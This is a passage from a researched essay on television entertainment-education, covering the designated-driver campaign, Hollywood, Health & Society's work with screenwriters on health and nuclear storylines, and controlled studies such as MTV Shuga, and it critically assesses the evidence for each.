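Even in one of the fuller treatments, the designated driver needed only a subplot. In "Loverboyd", an episode of the sitcom *Cheers* that TheTVDB's *Loverboyd* (2018) dates to 29 March 1990, the main plot is about Woody, a young barman whose girlfriend's rich father is sending her to study in Europe. Meanwhile Norm, a regular who is seldom without a beer, is the evening's designated driver, but he is "really, really thirsty" (Erickson, *Cheers : Loverboyd*). According to a school newspaper, Jesuit Roundup, Norm gets the job when his name is drawn from a hat, and he takes no interest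 in it until he thinks of dropping all the drunks at the bartender's house. He ends up calling the evening a "rewarding experience".

In these accounts of the episode, viewers see the whole procedure. The group chooses one person, that person doesn't drink, and everyone gets a lift, though not to the right house. A viewer could do the same that weekend. Nobody crashes a car or explains how alcohol slows reactions, and the joke about a thirsty Norm would have suited *Cheers* without any campaign. Harvard names *Cheers* among the shows that took part, and its campaign poster hung on the set, but the source that credits this particular episode to the project is the school newspaper.

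Lines this short can't have worked by transporting viewers into a story, but they may have corrected a mistaken belief about other people. In the surveys Atkin reports, two-fifths of drinkers thought that others excused drunk driving, when only about 5 per cent of the public did. When a popular character turns down a drink because he is driving, and his host thinks nothing of it, viewers see in a few seconds that refusing is normal. Correcting such a belief takes no plot, because viewers can keep their own values and only have to learn that most people already agree with them.

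One exposure probably has little effect. Atkin surveyed young adolescents before and after an episode of *Valerie's Family* in which teenagers at a party physically stop a drunken guest from driving. Those who watched were only slightly more likely than those who didn't to say they would restrain a friend. A passing remark should have less effect than a whole dramatic scene. Winsten was counting on repetition and told the *Crimson* he hoped that "the cumulative effect will be significant".

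Much of the repetition came from ordinary announcements. At Harvard's request, ABC, CBS and NBC promoted the designated driver between programmes, up to 20 times a week over the 1988 holidays. It was the first time the three had run simultaneous campaigns with the same message. By industry estimates, the donated airtime was worth more than $100 million a year, many times the project's own budget. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) cites a Gallup poll in which 67 per cent of people had seen a designated-driver message on television, up from 54 per cent the previous autumn. Viewers got the announcements and the dialogue over the same months, so the national figures can't separate their effects. Any success came from both together, along with the news coverage and the free soft drinks in bars.

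### Polls and breath tests

The phrase "designated driver" caught on and entered a Webster's dictionary in 1991. In polls by the Roper Organization, the share of adults who said they had stayed off alcohol at least once to drive others home rose from 29 per cent in 1989 to 37 per cent in 1991. Among adults under 30, it reached 52 per cent. By 1998, most adults who drank had been a designated driver or ridden with one.

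These polls are weaker evidence than they look. The first was taken after the campaign had started, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The share of people who have been a designated driver "at least once" also tends to rise over time, because someone who did it once in 1989 still counts in 1991. That probably doesn't fully explain a rise of eight points in two years. But the campaign was also making the role admirable, which gave people a reason to remember a sober evening as a turn as designated driver.

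Breath tests avoid some of these problems. For the National Roadside Survey, researchers stopped a national sample of drivers on weekend nights and asked them to take a confidential test, and about 95 per cent agreed. In 1986, 25.9 per cent had alcohol in their blood, compared with 16.9 per cent in 1996, a drop of about a third. A 2017 Harvard Business School case study describes this as perhaps the strongest evidence for the campaign. Howard Koh, who co-wrote it, is a professor at Harvard's school of public health, which reprints part of the study.

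The fall is real and can't be explained by people giving flattering answers, but its timing is uncertain. The surveys were ten years apart and the television campaign ran for only four of those years, so drivers may have become more sober before it began or after it ended. For instance, states were still raising their minimum drinking ages in 1986 and 1987, which could account for part of the change among young people.

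The same surveys asked drivers whether they were acting as designated drivers, and the share who said yes rose from 5 per cent in 1986 to 24.7 per cent in 1996. The link between the campaign and the breath tests is looser than that rise suggests. About two-thirds of the designated drivers in 1996 had no alcohol in their blood, which made them some 16.5 per cent of all drivers on the road. Sober designated drivers can't have been more than 5 per cent in 1986, so their share rose by at least 11.5 percentage points, while the share of all sober drivers rose by only 9. Some of the new designated drivers must therefore have replaced people who were already driving home sober, and many may have been the same sort of people, now calling themselves designated drivers. A wife who never drank much and always drove home in 1986 could have become a designated driver by 1996 without changing anything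 she did.

Two researchers outside Harvard, Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston, gave the campaign some credit. They studied drinking and driving among high school seniors from 1984 to 1997 and thought the practice had declined largely because young people had come to disapprove of it. They attributed this to higher drinking ages, the designated-driver campaign and the publicity around Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which peaked in about 1984. They did not work out how much each had contributed.

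### Sharing out the fall in deaths

Harvard's main evidence is a fall in deaths from alcohol-related crashes. The number of deaths had not fallen between 1985 and 1988, but it then dropped by 25 per cent, from 23,641 in 1988 to 17,699 in 1992. Deaths in other crashes fell by 5 per cent over the same four years.

The other crashes are a useful comparison because anything that made driving safer for everyone, such as better cars and roads, should have reduced both kinds of death. If alcohol-related deaths would also have fallen by 5 per cent without any special effort against drunk driving, there would have been about 22,459 in 1992. The actual number was 17,699, about 4,760 fewer.

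That gap of 4,760 deaths is the most that these figures allow us to credit to the campaign. Other things that affected drinking drivers but not sober ones also contributed to it, including new laws, stricter enforcement, changes in alcohol taxes, the continuing effect of the higher drinking age, and any general decline in drinking. If the campaign was responsible for a tenth of the gap, it prevented about 476 deaths in 1992, and if it was responsible for half, 2,380. The death figures can't show which share is closer to the truth, or whether the campaign prevented any deaths at all. Even a tenth would be a remarkable return on $1 million in grants.

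Dividing the gap into shares may be slightly misleading, because a law and a television campaign can depend on each other. Carl McDonald, a retired Texas police officer who went to work for MADD, recalls in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Driving home the message* that the drivers he arrested used to ask how else they were supposed to get home, since there were no taxis or buses where they lived. "The designated driver was the answer to that," he said. On his account, the police gave people a reason to stop driving drunk and the campaign gave them a way to do it, so a death prevented by the two together can't be credited to either alone.

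The timing of the fall in deaths is only modest evidence that the campaign worked. Deaths fell by 20 per cent between 1990 and 1992, which implies that there were about 22,100 in 1990, so the fall in the campaign's first two years was only about 6 per cent. Winsten had predicted a gradual effect, and a norm might well need two seasons of repetition before it changed behaviour. But the pattern would look the same if the main cause were something that began in 1990.

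Other groups were also campaigning against drunk driving. The Surgeon General held a workshop on it in December 1988, within months of Harvard's launch. Office of the Surgeon General (1989) called the workshop "the beginning of a coordinated campaign", and a national coalition grew out of it to promote its recommendations (Harris, *National Coalition to Prevent Impaired Driving*). By November 1992 the Entertainment Industries Council was also urging producers to show hosts taking a guest's keys or calling a cab (MacMinn 1992, *Television*).

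The improvement began before 1988. The share of fatally injured drivers who were over the legal limit fell from 43.8 per cent in 1982 to 37.5 per cent in 1988. A campaigner who gave these figures to the Los Angeles Times, in *Drivers Asked to 'Tie One on for Safety'*, credited her own organisation with the drop. Winsten agrees that MADD's work prepared the ground, but argues that its gains had begun to slip by the late 1980s.

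The largest number attached to the campaign is 50,000 lives. The American Prospect reports the project's claim that designated drivers saved "many of" the 50,000 people who had escaped death by the end of 1998. That total seems to be the sum of each year's drop in alcohol-related deaths from the 1988 level. Deaths stayed near 17,000 a year for some time after 1992, about 6,600 below 1988, and six years at that rate comes to roughly 40,000. The years from 1989 to 1992 add perhaps another 10,000. So the 50,000 includes lives saved by police and legislatures across the country, and "many of" doesn't specify how large the project's share was. The magazine adds that federal highway safety officials thought only the designated-driver campaign could explain the size of the decline, which is hard to accept when so many other causes were at work at the same time.

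Researchers might have settled the question with a comparison group, by keeping the scripts and announcements out of some regions for a year or two and checking whether deaths fell more slowly there. But the project's advantage was that three networks reached nearly everyone at once, and its organisers never planned a study on that scale. At the launch William DeJong, research director of Winsten's centre, said it would monitor attitudes but would not conduct "a full-blown investigation".

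### Critics of the designated driver

DeJong later became one of the idea's main critics. DeJong and Wallack (1992), in *Role of Designated Driver Program in the Prevention of Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, argue that broadcasters and the alcohol industry had drawn attention away from problems that cause the vast majority of alcohol-related deaths and injuries. They wanted public health advocates to push for sobriety checkpoints, higher alcohol taxes, changes to alcohol advertising and proper enforcement of the ban on selling to minors. They were willing to keep designated drivers as part of that programme.

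"Vast majority" may be too strong for the deaths. Lawrence Wallack himself had earlier cited an estimate that alcohol killed between 50,000 and 75,000 Americans a year. On that estimate, crashes that killed nearly 24,000 would account for about a third to a half. That would still leave many deaths from other causes, such as liver disease, that a designated driver cannot prevent.

Their suspicion about the industry is better supported. Brewers and distillers endorsed the designated driver because, according to HuffPost, drunk driving gave the industry "a black eye". The idea also let everyone but the driver keep buying drinks. Broadcasters had money at stake too, since the mass media carried about $1.5 billion of alcohol advertising a year. Ray Chavira, a board member of the Latino Council on Alcohol and Tobacco, wrote to the Los Angeles Times about this months after the launch. His letter,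 *Ban Booze Ads?* (1988), argued that the new dialogue would not threaten the networks' income from beer and wine commercials, whereas a ban on the commercials would.

All this helps to explain why the campaign met so little resistance, but it does not show that the campaign held back stronger measures. Showing that would require an example of a law or tax that failed because politicians felt the designated driver had dealt with the problem, and DeJong and Wallack's argument is more about where attention went. The Boston episode is evidence against such an effect, because the same people promoted designated drivers and kept pressing for harsher penalties. Harvard also lists new laws among the reasons that deaths fell nationally.

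There is little research on whether promoting designated drivers reduces drunk driving. *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Programs for Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (Ditter, Elder and colleagues, 2005) found only one study of a population-wide campaign that met its quality criteria. In that study, the share of people who always chose a designated driver rose by 13 percentage points, but there was no significant change in how many said they had driven after drinking too much or had ridden with someone who had.

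The other eight studies looked at bars and similar places that rewarded designated drivers, usually with free drinks, much as the Boston restaurants had. Seven counted the customers who identified themselves as designated drivers, and the average gain was 0.9 drivers a night. The eighth had a more encouraging result, a fall of six percentage points in the share of people who reported driving while intoxicated or riding with an intoxicated driver. Ditter and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge either kind of programme, which leaves open the possibility that they work. *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown*, a summary of the review, points out that the reviewers also did not ask whether having a designated driver makes a given trip safer.

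A trip is safer only if the driver is sober, and many designated drivers aren't. In the 1996 roadside survey, about a third of them had been drinking, although 95 per cent were below a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent. A 2013 study in a Florida college town, on the night before a big football game, found that 35 per cent had been drinking. Some groups evidently take the designated driver to be whoever has drunk least, though a driver who has had one beer is still much safer than one who has had six. MADD now asks people to choose a "designated nondrinking driver", which suggests that the original message didn't fully get through.

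Passengers who know that they have a lift may also drink more than they otherwise would. A paper on whether the use of designated drivers promotes excessive alcohol consumption calls this probably the most common criticism of the programmes. These passengers may then fall down the stairs or walk into traffic. Such injuries might not appear in counts of alcohol-related crashes, so those counts could make a campaign look better than it was overall.

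Winsten does not seem to have answered DeJong and Wallack point by point, but his replies to the general charge are consistent. In 1988 he called alcohol abuse "an enormous problem area" and said the project had tried to find an achievable goal within it. He had an early draft of a plan for tackling problem drinking as a whole, but it was far from being carried out. By 2010 he credited the fall in deaths to the combination of new laws, stricter enforcement and the campaign. He also argued that by the late 1980s Americans had already accepted the case against drunk driving, but many didn't want to give up drinking with friends, and using a designated driver meant they didn't have to. This is a fair defence of choosing a narrow goal, but it doesn't address the complaint that the narrow goal suited the people who sold alcohol.

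The small target also had a limit. According to Harvard's account, most of the progress came among social drinkers, while problem drinkers hardly changed. This fits the death figures after the four seasons ended, which stayed at about 17,000 a year for several years and then fell slowly to 11,731 in 2014, half the 1988 figure. Annual deaths fell by a little under 6,000 in the first four years of the decline and by a little under 6,000 again over the following twenty-two.

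## Hollywood, Health and Society: experts on call for screenwriters

At Hollywood, Health & Society, the exchange often begins with a writer's question, perhaps about a kidney transplant or a missile launch, whereas Harvard's staff knew which line of dialogue they wanted before they met any writers. By September 2024, according to its leaflet, Hollywood, Health & Society had handled more than 4,800 inquiries and helped with over 2,600 storylines that aired. Harvard's campaign got its message into about 160 programmes. This comparison makes consultation look a little better than it should, since the 2,600 seem to include any storyline an expert helped with, even if the expert only corrected the name of a drug.

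### How the CDC came to Hollywood

Writers' calls to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the late 1990s are only part of the programme's origin. Sandra de Castro Buffington, who directed the programme until 2012, told The Nation's Health, a newspaper of the American Public Health Association, that the CDC had asked a team evaluating its HIV education to consider Hollywood as a partner. The team's answer, she said, was a "resounding yes". Both accounts may be true, but in hers the CDC was looking for an audience rather than responding to writers who wanted facts. Her version fits the CDC's *Entertainment Education* page, which called films and television "great outlets for our health messages".

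In 1998 the CDC set up a small unit in its director's office to answer writers' questions and study how their shows affected audiences. It was particularly interested in soap operas. A 1999 survey found that regular soap viewers reported more health concerns than other people, so the agency created an award for health storylines in daytime drama that October.

The unit worked from Atlanta and soon had more inquiries than it could handle. Officials also wanted an office in California and advice from people who knew the industry. In 2000, as Folb and Rosenthal recount, the CDC invited bids from outside government to take over the work. The Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California won a five-year award. It had opened that year with a gift from Lear, the producer who told the story of the Fonz's library card. Writers probably found a university center named after Lear easier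 to trust than a government agency, since American television has rarely welcomed official advice on its plots.

### From the phone call to the broadcast

Staff take writers' calls and emails seven days a week. Some writers need a single fact, while others need an hour with a specialist, whom the staff look for in a large database of volunteers. The specialist may talk to one writer by phone or visit the writers' room, where all of a show's writers plan its episodes.

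The staff coach experts before a visit. Buffington told Grist, an environmental magazine, that she would advise a climate scientist to open with a real person or community, because writers want "the grit of real life". She also asked experts to imagine reaching 20 million people in an hour and to choose three messages, which is hard for them because they know so much. Her staff then put the messages into a form that writers could use, and she said that characters' dialogue often came directly from these messages.

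A 2009 episode of the hospital drama *ER* went through the whole process. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had funded the programme's work on global health, and Buffington arranged for the surgeon Atul Gawande to brief the show's writers. Gawande had helped write the World Health Organization's new surgical safety checklist, which a team confirms aloud during an operation. He answered the three-message question, the programme's staff turned his answers into a tip sheet, and the writers wrote the checklist into the plot, where it saves a kidney transplant patient. According to Buffington, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital used the episode to start discussing the checklist with their colleagues.

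Writers who haven't asked for a briefing can also use tip sheets. A typical one describes who is at risk from a disease, its symptoms, how to prevent it and a few real cases. By about 2004 the staff were preparing more than 130, on subjects from skin cancer to smallpox. They also hold panels at the Writers Guild, which draw 75 to 100 writers, and organise field trips. Writers have visited NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and toured poor neighbourhoods by bus to hear residents' stories.

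The CDC's daytime award grew into the annual Sentinel Awards, which cover several kinds of programme. According to a CDC page from 2012, the agency first judged nominees on scientific accuracy and health message, and Hollywood, Health & Society then picked finalists for their entertainment value. Folb and Rosenthal describe the awards as an incentive and note that television writers rarely get public recognition.

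Writers decide whether any of this reaches the screen. Buffington described her staff as a resource for writers, with "no control over the end product". Some powerful writers do support the programme. Neal Baer, a doctor who often telephoned the CDC while writing for *ER*, went on to run *Law & Order: SVU* and co-chair the programme's board. Even he told The Nation's Health that he set out to tell great stories, not to educate. An episode may take from several months to a year to air, so consultation is a poor way to spread urgent news.

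### The claim to have no agenda

Buffington said that every special interest group in the world was after television writers, and that the writers trusted her staff because "we never push an agenda". She was right in the sense that her staff don't write scripts and can't make anyone use what an expert says. She also said that they don't pitch storylines, but in the same interview she called every exchange with a writer an opportunity to "drop in another topic or point them in a new direction".

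The programme's new directions have often followed grants. Money from the Gates Foundation preceded the *ER* briefing. The California Endowment, a health foundation, paid the programme to explain the Affordable Care Act to writers and correct myths about it while the two main parties were fighting over the law. The CDC gave Buffington what she called a "mandate" to take up climate change. N Square, a funder concerned with nuclear weapons, paid for a campaign that Folb and Rosenthal say was meant to "inform and inspire" storylines, a more ambitious aim than answering writers' questions.

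Some of the programme's advice also goes beyond accuracy. Since 2018 it has worked with the Southern California Clinical and Translational Science Institute, a medical research body, to encourage stories about new treatments. Korobkova, Giaccardi Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *The Future is Now*, studied television scripts for this partnership and found that most fictional clinical trials looked trustworthy, though a substantial minority involved lies, harm or other abuses. They advise storytellers to be careful about portraying trials as "untrustworthy, unethical, or even harmful". That may be good advice if trials go wrong more often on television than in life. But a drama about a corrupt trial can be accurate, and a research institute has its own reasons for wanting people to trust trials.

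Buffington also told Grist that the programme took no money from special interest groups and a climate grant would have to come from a foundation or a government. The 2024 leaflet's list of past and present funders includes two advocacy groups, the Plastic Pollution Coalition and Caring Across Generations. It also includes the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for American military restraint, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Either the rule has changed or the staff don't count these funders as special interest groups.

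None of these grants shows that a funder dictated a fact or a script. The claim of neutrality is reasonable on a subject like the symptoms of diabetes, where almost any competent expert would tell a writer the same thing. But informed people disagree about nuclear policy, so the choice of expert can largely determine the conclusion a writer hears.

### A soap opera and an AIDS hotline

The programme's most cited success came in August 2001, when Tony, a character in the soap opera *The Bold and the Beautiful*, learned he had HIV. He told his fiancée, Kristen, and they later married and adopted a baby in Africa. The programme asked the network for a public service announcement at a dramatic point in the story, and the actor who played Tony gave viewers the number of the CDC's AIDS hotline. On 13 August, the day Tony told Kristen, the hotline received 5,313 calls.

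This was the busiest day of the year, according to Buffington, and a *60 Minutes* segment, two MTV specials and a national testing campaign all drew far fewer calls. The Nation's Health reported her as saying it was the hotline's highest volume to date, but that can't be right. In 1992 the film *Something to Live For*, about a young woman with AIDS, and an announcement by its star, Molly Ringwald, brought the same hotline 189,000 calls in 24 hours, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (1992). That is about 35 times as many as the soap opera brought in. The film had 24 million viewers, and AIDS was still nearly always fatal, so it would be unreasonable to expect a soap opera in 2001 to match it.

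The best evidence is the timing of the calls. *Increases in Calls to the CDC National STD and AIDS Hotline* (Kennedy, O'Leary and colleagues, 2004) reports attempted calls hour by hour. The hotline's number appeared on screen after two episodes, and on both days calls rose sharply in the one-hour slots during and just after the broadcast. It is hard to think of another reason for a rise in those particular hours. Like the Mexican hotline records, the result doesn't rely on viewers' memories or stated intentions.

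The figure of 5,313 is a daily total, so it includes people who would have called anyway. The study also can't separate the effect of Tony's story from that of the advertisement. Hollywood, Health & Society made this fairly clear in its 2002 award announcement, which said that the spike came after the advertisement. A fairer test would have shown the actor and the number on some days without the story. The study does show that a story followed by a telephone number can get people to ask for information within the hour, but not whether the callers then went for an HIV test.

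### Organ donation in *Numb3rs*

Buffington made a bolder claim about *Numb3rs*, a crime drama in which a mathematician helps the FBI. She told Grist that 10 per cent of the people who saw an episode on organ transplants signed up as donors, adding, "They didn't just talk about it; they actually signed up!" The episode, "Harvest", had 13.36 million viewers when it aired on 27 January 2006, so her figure would mean more than 1.3 million new donors.

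The Communication Initiative's *Motivating Television Viewers to Become Organ Donors*, a summary of the programme's own case study, describes how the episode came about. J. David Harden, one of the show's writers, contacted Hollywood, Health & Society after reading a news story about the sale of human organs in the developing world. Its staff sent him material and arranged a phone call with a transplant surgeon, who told him that the United States had no black market in organs and suggested a story about the shortage of donors.

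Harden kept his black-market plot in the finished episode, in which criminals bring girls from India to America to sell their kidneys, and one girl dies. But he also used what the surgeon had told him about waiting lists and the computer system that matches organs to patients. At the end, over dinner, four of the main characters persuade a fifth to become a donor, and one of them shows the donor sticker on his driving licence. The scene was a direct result of the consultation, and a small example of teaching through observational learning.

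To learn what viewers thought, researchers posted surveys on show websites, in chat rooms and on fan sites. The surveys covered six transplant storylines in four series and drew 4,473 responses, according to McKenzie-Mohr & Associates' *Motivating Television Viewers to Become Organ Donors*. An earlier outline of the evaluation, *Impact of prime time drama TV and news media stories* (Morgan, Huang and colleagues, 2006), lists an official of the federal Division of Transplantation as an author, so at least one evaluator had an interest in the outcome.

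| Storyline | Non-donors who became potential donors, by their own account |
|---|---|
| *Numb3rs* | 10.3% |
| *CSI: NY* | 9.8% |
| *House*, first storyline | 8.1% |
| *House*, second storyline | 3.8% |
| *Grey's Anatomy* | 3.8% |

Buffington's 10 per cent is evidently the top line of this table, but she misdescribed it. It is a share of the respondents who were not yet donors, not of everyone who watched, and people who fill in surveys on fan sites are a small and unusually keen part of an audience. *The Power of Narratives* (Morgan, Movius and Cody, 2009), the published study, describes viewers who were more likely to "decide to donate organs". Nobody appears to have checked the respondents' answers against a donor register.

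*Numb3rs* was the only one of these shows that explicitly encouraged donation and had a character sign up, yet it beat *CSI: NY* by only half a percentage point. The researchers' statistical test shows that the storylines differed overall, but not that *Numb3rs* did better than *CSI: NY*. The gap with *Grey's Anatomy* is 6.5 points, some of which could come from the shows having different fans.

Viewers of *Numb3rs* also picked up the idea that people can buy and sell organs on a black market in the United States. Their average agreement was 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.65 among viewers of *Grey's Anatomy*. Even the lower average is above the middle of the scale, so many people evidently believed this without learning it from *Numb3rs*.

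Cohen (2012) tested this more directly in a small experiment, *Exploring Subtext Processing in Narrative Persuasion*, which randomly assigned 201 students to watch "Harvest" or an episode about bird flu. Those who saw "Harvest" were no more favourable to organ donation and no more willing to talk about it. The only clear difference was that they believed more strongly in the American black market for organs, which the surgeon had tried to keep out of the script. They averaged 4.51 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.79 for the bird flu group. The experiment was not quite a fair test of the dinner scene, because Cohen cut it for about half of the "Harvest" group and 60 per cent of the students were already registered donors.

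### *Royal Pains* and the question of who watches

In 2015 the writers of *Royal Pains*, a light drama about a private doctor in the Hamptons, asked for help with a story about Anna, a transgender teenager whose oestrogen treatment was worsening her clotting disorder. The programme found them John Turco, a specialist in hormone treatment, but the writers wanted more than a medical puzzle. In the episode, the doctor first hesitates to let Anna continue her treatment, then realises that stopping would endanger her mental health. The 11-minute story aired on 23 June, three weeks after the former Olympic champion Caitlyn Jenner appeared as a woman on the cover of *Vanity Fair*.

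The programme's staff had read the script in advance but had too little time to survey viewers before the broadcast, so the network posted a link to a questionnaire on the show's social media pages afterwards. Respondents had to have seen at least one of the three latest episodes. Folb and Rosenthal report that those who had seen Anna's story were more supportive of transgender people, and of policies in their favour, than regular viewers who had missed it. Seeing transgender people in the news, including Jenner, made no such difference.

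The design avoids the crudest form of selection bias because both groups liked *Royal Pains*. The network also had not advertised Anna's story, so few people can have tuned in because of it. But viewers who never miss an episode may differ from occasional ones, and those who follow a show online and answer its questionnaires are not typical of either kind of viewer.

To deal with such differences, researchers compare viewers with non-viewers who are otherwise similar. According to Hollywood, Health & Society's list of its studies, the *Royal Pains* comparison group matched the viewers demographically. For some other projects, the Lear Center uses a more elaborate method called propensity score matching. Researchers use traits such as age, politics and viewing habits to estimate how likely each person was to watch. They then pair each viewer with a non-viewer who had the same chance of watching,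 say 60 per cent. Age and politics can't easily explain any difference in attitudes that remains.

Matching can only account for what the questionnaire covered. If the woman who watched has a transgender cousin and the questionnaire never mentions relatives, the comparison will be wrong even though the match looks perfect. This could also affect the most striking result of the *Royal Pains* study. The more shows with transgender characters people had seen, the more positive their attitudes were, and the pattern was strongest among conservatives who had seen two or more. The shows may have changed their minds, but conservatives who choose to watch a second such show were probably less hostile to begin with. Folb and Rosenthal also report that conservatives were more likely to react to Anna's story with disgust, and liberals with hope.

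A survey before and after a broadcast can at least show that the same people changed, but it can't show why unless it also includes a similar group who missed the programme. Most of the Lear Center's studies of dramas are surveys of one kind or the other. The center describes only two of the studies on its list as experiments, one on its own videos about ageing and one on a segment of *The Daily Show*. Folb and Rosenthal say they usually put realism ahead of the strict control needed to establish cause, because writers and networks want to know how real audiences respond at home. They are also reluctant to use research as a "stick" against an industry whose goodwill they need. This is a reason to give more weight to tests by people who don't depend on that goodwill, though it doesn't make Folb and Rosenthal's results wrong.

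### *Madam Secretary* and the missiles

The programme's work on nuclear weapons is the nearest precedent for putting AI risk on television. In both cases, the danger is a technological catastrophe that has not happened, and a few officials make the important decisions. After N Square's grant came in 2015, the staff advised six series, including *MacGyver*, *Hawaii Five-O* and *NCIS: Los Angeles*. Most of them made episodes that touched on the subject. The writers of *Madam Secretary*, a CBS drama about an American secretary of state, took the most interest. The staff brought several nuclear experts to their writers' room, including Ernest Moniz, President Obama's former energy secretary.

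The result was "Night Watch", the fourth-season finale, which CBS broadcast on 20 May 2018. The fictional president believes that another country has launched missiles at the United States and announces a retaliatory strike. With seconds to spare, his staff discover that the attack was a simulation gone wrong and call off the strike. The secretary of state then argues with Pentagon officials that the country should end hair-trigger alert, the practice of keeping land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. Viewers can understand the policy without a lecture because they see how little time the president has to discover his mistake. The episode is also slanted toward ending the policy, since the secretary of state is the heroine of the series.

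The episode had 8.73 million viewers, and the programme built a campaign around it. Its staff, the network and groups working against nuclear proliferation posted on social media during the broadcast, and *Madam Secretary* trended on Twitter for two hours. Moniz and one of the show's producers answered questions on Reddit, with 6,000 people following. More than 100 people from the industry came to a screening the programme held with the Ploughshares Fund, which funds groups working to reduce nuclear dangers.

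Grace Kim, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Rosenthal surveyed regular viewers of the show before and after the finale. They found that viewers knew more about hair-trigger alert after the finale, controlling for party, demographics and how much they had seen about nuclear issues in the news. The gain was larger among viewers who were more liberal, anti-war and anti-nuclear.

Folb and Rosenthal don't mention any change in attitudes or behaviour. Judging from its title, Kim's dissertation covered both, so they would probably have mentioned a clear shift in either. They also don't say how much knowledge increased, or whether there was a comparison group that missed the episode. Without one, we can't rule out that the first survey contributed to the gain, since a viewer who has just failed to answer a question about hair-trigger alert is likely to notice when a character explains it.

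Even at face value, the result is modest. The episode taught viewers a fact about nuclear policy, and those who already disliked nuclear weapons learned it best. Advocates may be glad of better-informed supporters, but there is no sign that the episode won over anyone who thought the missiles should stay on alert. Viewers of Tony's story could call a number shown during the closing credits, but a viewer alarmed by "Night Watch" could do nothing that would take a missile off alert, and could at most write to Congress or follow a discussion on Reddit.

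Later research on *Madam Secretary* suggests that the show could do more than inform. Folb and Rosenthal describe a study of a two-part story about the separation of migrant families. Among the show's viewers, those who had seen the story were more inclusive towards immigrants, and more likely to take related action, than those who hadn't. The difference in attitudes appeared only among viewers who were not very religious. The study compared people after the broadcast, so it has the same weaknesses as the *Royal Pains* survey. If the difference is real, one reason may be that people find it easier to feel for a child in a detention centre than to form an opinion on the launch status of a missile.

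### Funding and work in 2025 and 2026

The programme depends entirely on grants, and it is not clear whether the CDC still provides any. The agency comes first in the 2024 leaflet's list of funders, which mixes past and present ones. On its *About Us* page, Hollywood, Health & Society thanks the CDC, the Gates Foundation and others for support "over the past 20 years". Neither source gives the date of the CDC's most recent funding.

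Some federal money has continued to reach Hollywood, Health & Society indirectly. The National Institutes of Health fund the Southern California research institute behind the work on new treatments. In 2022 the institute renewed its support for the program for another five years, so that support should last into 2027.

The consultations continued. According to the Norman Lear Center's *Our Latest News*, the staff briefed the writers of *The Pitt*, a hospital drama that began in 2025, on problems in health care. They also partnered with the Entertainment Industries Council, which had once urged producers to show party hosts taking away a drunk guest's keys. They renamed the Sentinel Awards after Lear, who had died in 2023, and *The Pitt* was among the seven series that won in 2025. The center has since announced that *The Pitt* is leading viewers to act on organ donation and end-of-life planning.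 Given the earlier claims about *Numb3rs*, it would be useful to know how many of these viewers registered as organ donors.

It is also hard to tell how much the outreach changes what appears on television overall. For the partnership on new treatments, Korobkova and colleagues searched 53,508 television and film scripts from 2016 to 2022 for 41 terms such as "clinical trial" and "stem cell". From 2016 to 2020, 2.3 per cent of scripts contained at least one of these terms. The share rose to 3.6 per cent in 2021, when the pandemic had put medical research in the news, and fell to 2.6 per cent in 2022. The programme had been encouraging such stories since 2018. The researchers meant these figures as a baseline rather than a test, and a few good episodes could matter without moving the total. But the figures give no sign that four years of briefings had made the subject common.

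The same researchers interviewed ten writers and producers, most of them from medical shows, who were keen to hear about new treatments and found outside advice useful if it suited the world of their show. But those who worked for broadcast networks or on newer shows said executives avoided anything that might cause anger on social media. They also said that writers had less say in what got made as broadcasters took control of more stages of production. The programme has spent more than twenty years winning writers' trust, but that trust is much less useful if executives make the decisions.

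## What controlled studies show about the method

Nearly all the evidence so far compares people who chose to watch a programme with people who didn't, or one year with the next. In a controlled study, people don't choose whether they are in the group that watches. Researchers running a randomised trial assign people to the groups by chance, so the groups should be alike even in ways the researchers didn't measure. When researchers can't randomise, they look for a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the outcome, such as the reach of a transmitter, determines who can watch.

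### A region without the serial

In July 1993 Radio Tanzania began *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a serial about family planning and HIV made using Sabido's method. The Dodoma transmitter, in central Tanzania, broadcast other programmes in that slot until 1995. Everett Rogers and colleagues (1999) surveyed people inside and outside the Dodoma broadcast area to find out whether people changed faster where they could hear the serial.

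The serial seems to have influenced family planning. The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data* links it to changes in the number of children people wanted, in men's reported use of contraception and in the share of married women who were pregnant. Population Media Center usually reports that contraceptive use among married women rose by 10 percentage points in two years in the broadcast area and stayed flat in Dodoma, which did not yet receive the serial. After the serial reached Dodoma, use rose there by 16 points. This later rise strengthens the case because any other explanation has to account for both increases.

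The size of the effect is harder to believe. According to The Communication Initiative, 53 per cent of people in the broadcast area had listened at least once by 1995. If the serial caused the whole 10-point rise, it changed the equivalent of nearly one in five of the people it reached. Rogers and Singhal expected such programmes to change only 1 or 2 per cent. People who never listened may have heard the message in conversation, but other causes probably also contributed.

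The design's main weakness is that it had only one comparison region, Dodoma. However many people the researchers interviewed there, they couldn't separate the effect of having no serial from the effect of anything else that touched the whole region, such as a bad harvest or a shortage of clinics. The HIV results in *Entertainment-Education and HIV/AIDS Prevention* (2000) have the same limit because they come from the same experiment.

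Still, most evaluators have had to rely on weaker comparisons. When Vaughan, Regis and St. Catherine studied *Apwe Plezi*, a radio soap that ran in St Lucia from 1996 to 1998, they had no region without the broadcast to use as a control, so they compared surveys from before and after the serial, and listeners with non-listeners. The serial's makers had coined a slang word for condoms, and 16 per cent of people in the second survey knew it. Because the word was invented for the serial, this is good evidence that the serial reached those people, directly or through friends, but not that any of them used a condom.

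### *MTV Shuga* in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young people, sex and HIV, produced by a charity that MTV set up. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019), Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested it on about 5,000 young adults in Nigerian cities. They randomly assigned people to watch either *Shuga* or a drama with no educational aim, so both groups got a free show and only the content differed.

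About eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and were about twice as likely to get tested for it. Chlamydia infections fell by roughly half among women. The chlamydia result is unusually strong evidence because it comes from medical tests, which participants can't skew by telling interviewers what they want to hear.

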